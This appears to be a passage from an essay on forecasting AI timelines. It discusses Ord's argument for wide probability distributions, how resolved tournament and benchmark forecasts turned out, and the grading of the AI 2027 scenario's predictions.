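Reporting 75% when the true probability is 95% gives a squared error of 0.04, which is 25 times the 0.0016 from reporting 60% when the true probability is 56%. Timeline forecasters therefore gain a good deal by writing 60% instead of "likely", but almost nothing by refining that to 56%.

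The study showed that people can make fine distinctions about events when the questions have clear answers and the forecasters can learn from the results. Nobody has shown that they can do so for an event like AGI, which has a disputed definition and no earlier cases.

### Broad timelines

In Forethought, Ord accepts most of the critics' premises but draws a different conclusion. He thinks everyone should give a probability distribution, and a very wide one. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

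Ord's main argument against narrow forecasts is the lasting disagreement among well-informed people. Anyone who makes a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that any of the others sees the matter more clearly. Ord adds that most of these people have wide distributions themselves. In Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts from 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

An interval that wide can still guide a decision, because most decisions depend on the chance that AI arrives before a particular date. Ord uses his own writing as an example, estimating that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The risk lowers the book's expected value by roughly a fifth, which a good enough idea can easily make up for. Under Kokotajlo's spring forecast, AI that matches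 top experts had a more than even chance of arriving within five years. Their milestones differ slightly, but knowing which of them is right would help a writer more than a narrower interval from either.

Ord also recommends hedging against early AI, because the world is least ready for it. Suppose that extra work on any one period brings diminishing returns, so that the best plan divides effort in proportion to each period's probability multiplied by the good that the work would do there. Kokotajlo's spring forecast then leads to these shares:

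| Arrival | Probability | Share of effort | Share if early work does twice as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present US presidential term | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Next term | 35% | 35% | 27% |
| Later or never | 37% | 37% | 29% |

Planning only for the most likely term would ignore the other 65% of the probability. Ord thinks governments and universities should hedge more against early AI, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on it. Slow projects can be very valuable if there is time for them. For example, Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. If AI arrives later, governments and perhaps the leading companies will also have changed, so work that relies on the people now in power would lose much of its value.

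Ord warns policymakers against using uncertainty as an excuse. A minister who hears that the range is wide may choose a convenient date within it. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it will probably last until AI is already changing the world.

A wide forecast can still be overconfident. Ord's spring distribution gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by about the spring of 2029. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues put the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, Ord was far too confident that transformative AI would not come early, even though his forecast covered most of a century.

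### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI have now resolved, and they allow a partial test of both sides. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

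| What happened | Probability from subject experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same unexpected progress in language models raised all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have given the combination a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

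The mistake was specific to AI, since the same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and typical individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat that rule either.

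The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of forecasts in October. These are some of the misses:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
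| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

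He traces his own errors to early 2025, when nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Because of this doubt, he put many of his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. Neither theory supported a forecast in the middle, though it looked like a cautious compromise.

Todd's forecasts do not show that his intervals were too narrow. Two of the five he could check missed, both because progress was faster than he expected. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. The direction of the errors is more informative, because he, the experts and the superforecasters all underestimated progress.

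There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year's AI results. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

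### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dated predictions, so its authors could compare them with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of progress by comparing actual change with predicted change over the same period. If a quantity was predicted to rise by 10 points and rose by 6, it progressed at 60% of the predicted pace.

In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65%. At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

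The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the results. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time-horizon grade also depends on which prediction progress is measured against. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical fast run of the original model, but only 66% of the pace shown on the faulty chart that most people saw.

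AI's speedup of AI software research as a whole, a broader measure than coding uplift, received a low grade for a different reason. One of the authors explains in a comment at Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speedup directly, so the figure is "more of an educated guess". The grade was low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario, so it partly reflects a change in their own opinion.

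By August the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may be because they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the list. On one of these, SWE-bench Verified, AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted improvement.

The authors named public attention to AI as their biggest error. The scenario had predicted a rise in a survey measure of how much the issue matters to people, but the measure did not rise. The authors wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, and people who write resolution criteria often notice such problems too late. But forecasters who replace a measure after seeing an unfavorable result can make almost any prediction look correct. The authors kept the bad grade and explained their doubt next to it, so readers can judge for themselves.

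Outsiders can also do the grading. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose maintainer has no connection with the authors, gives each prediction a page with evidence for and against it and a history of changes. AI agents collect the evidence, and the maintainer approves every status change. Outside grading removes the conflict of interest, but the grader must still interpret vague predictions.

### From scores to milestones

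Good scores on forecasts of benchmarks and revenue can support a theory of AI progress, and so indirectly a date for AGI. Suppose someone thinks a fast theory and a slow one are equally likely. If the fast theory gave this year's results a 40% chance and the slow one gave them 10%, the results should move the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises the fast theory's probability to 80%. If the fast theory gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and the slow one gives 10%, the overall forecast rises from 35% to 50%.

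The scores don't test the 60% chance of AGI by 2030 under the fast theory. That chance depends on whether an AI that continues the trend would also have the abilities that benchmarks leave out, and two people who predicted every benchmark score perfectly could still disagree about that. If the chance were only 20%, the same excellent scores would raise the overall forecast from 15% to 18%.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on catastrophic risks over the rest of the century. The finding doesn't cover AGI dates, but it is a reason not to adopt someone's long-range forecast just because they accurately predicted last year's benchmark results.

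One of the tournament's AGI questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. If one person gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gave it 50%, a negative result would be stronger evidence, favouring the first by 1.8 to 1, provided that both had meant the same thing by "AGI".
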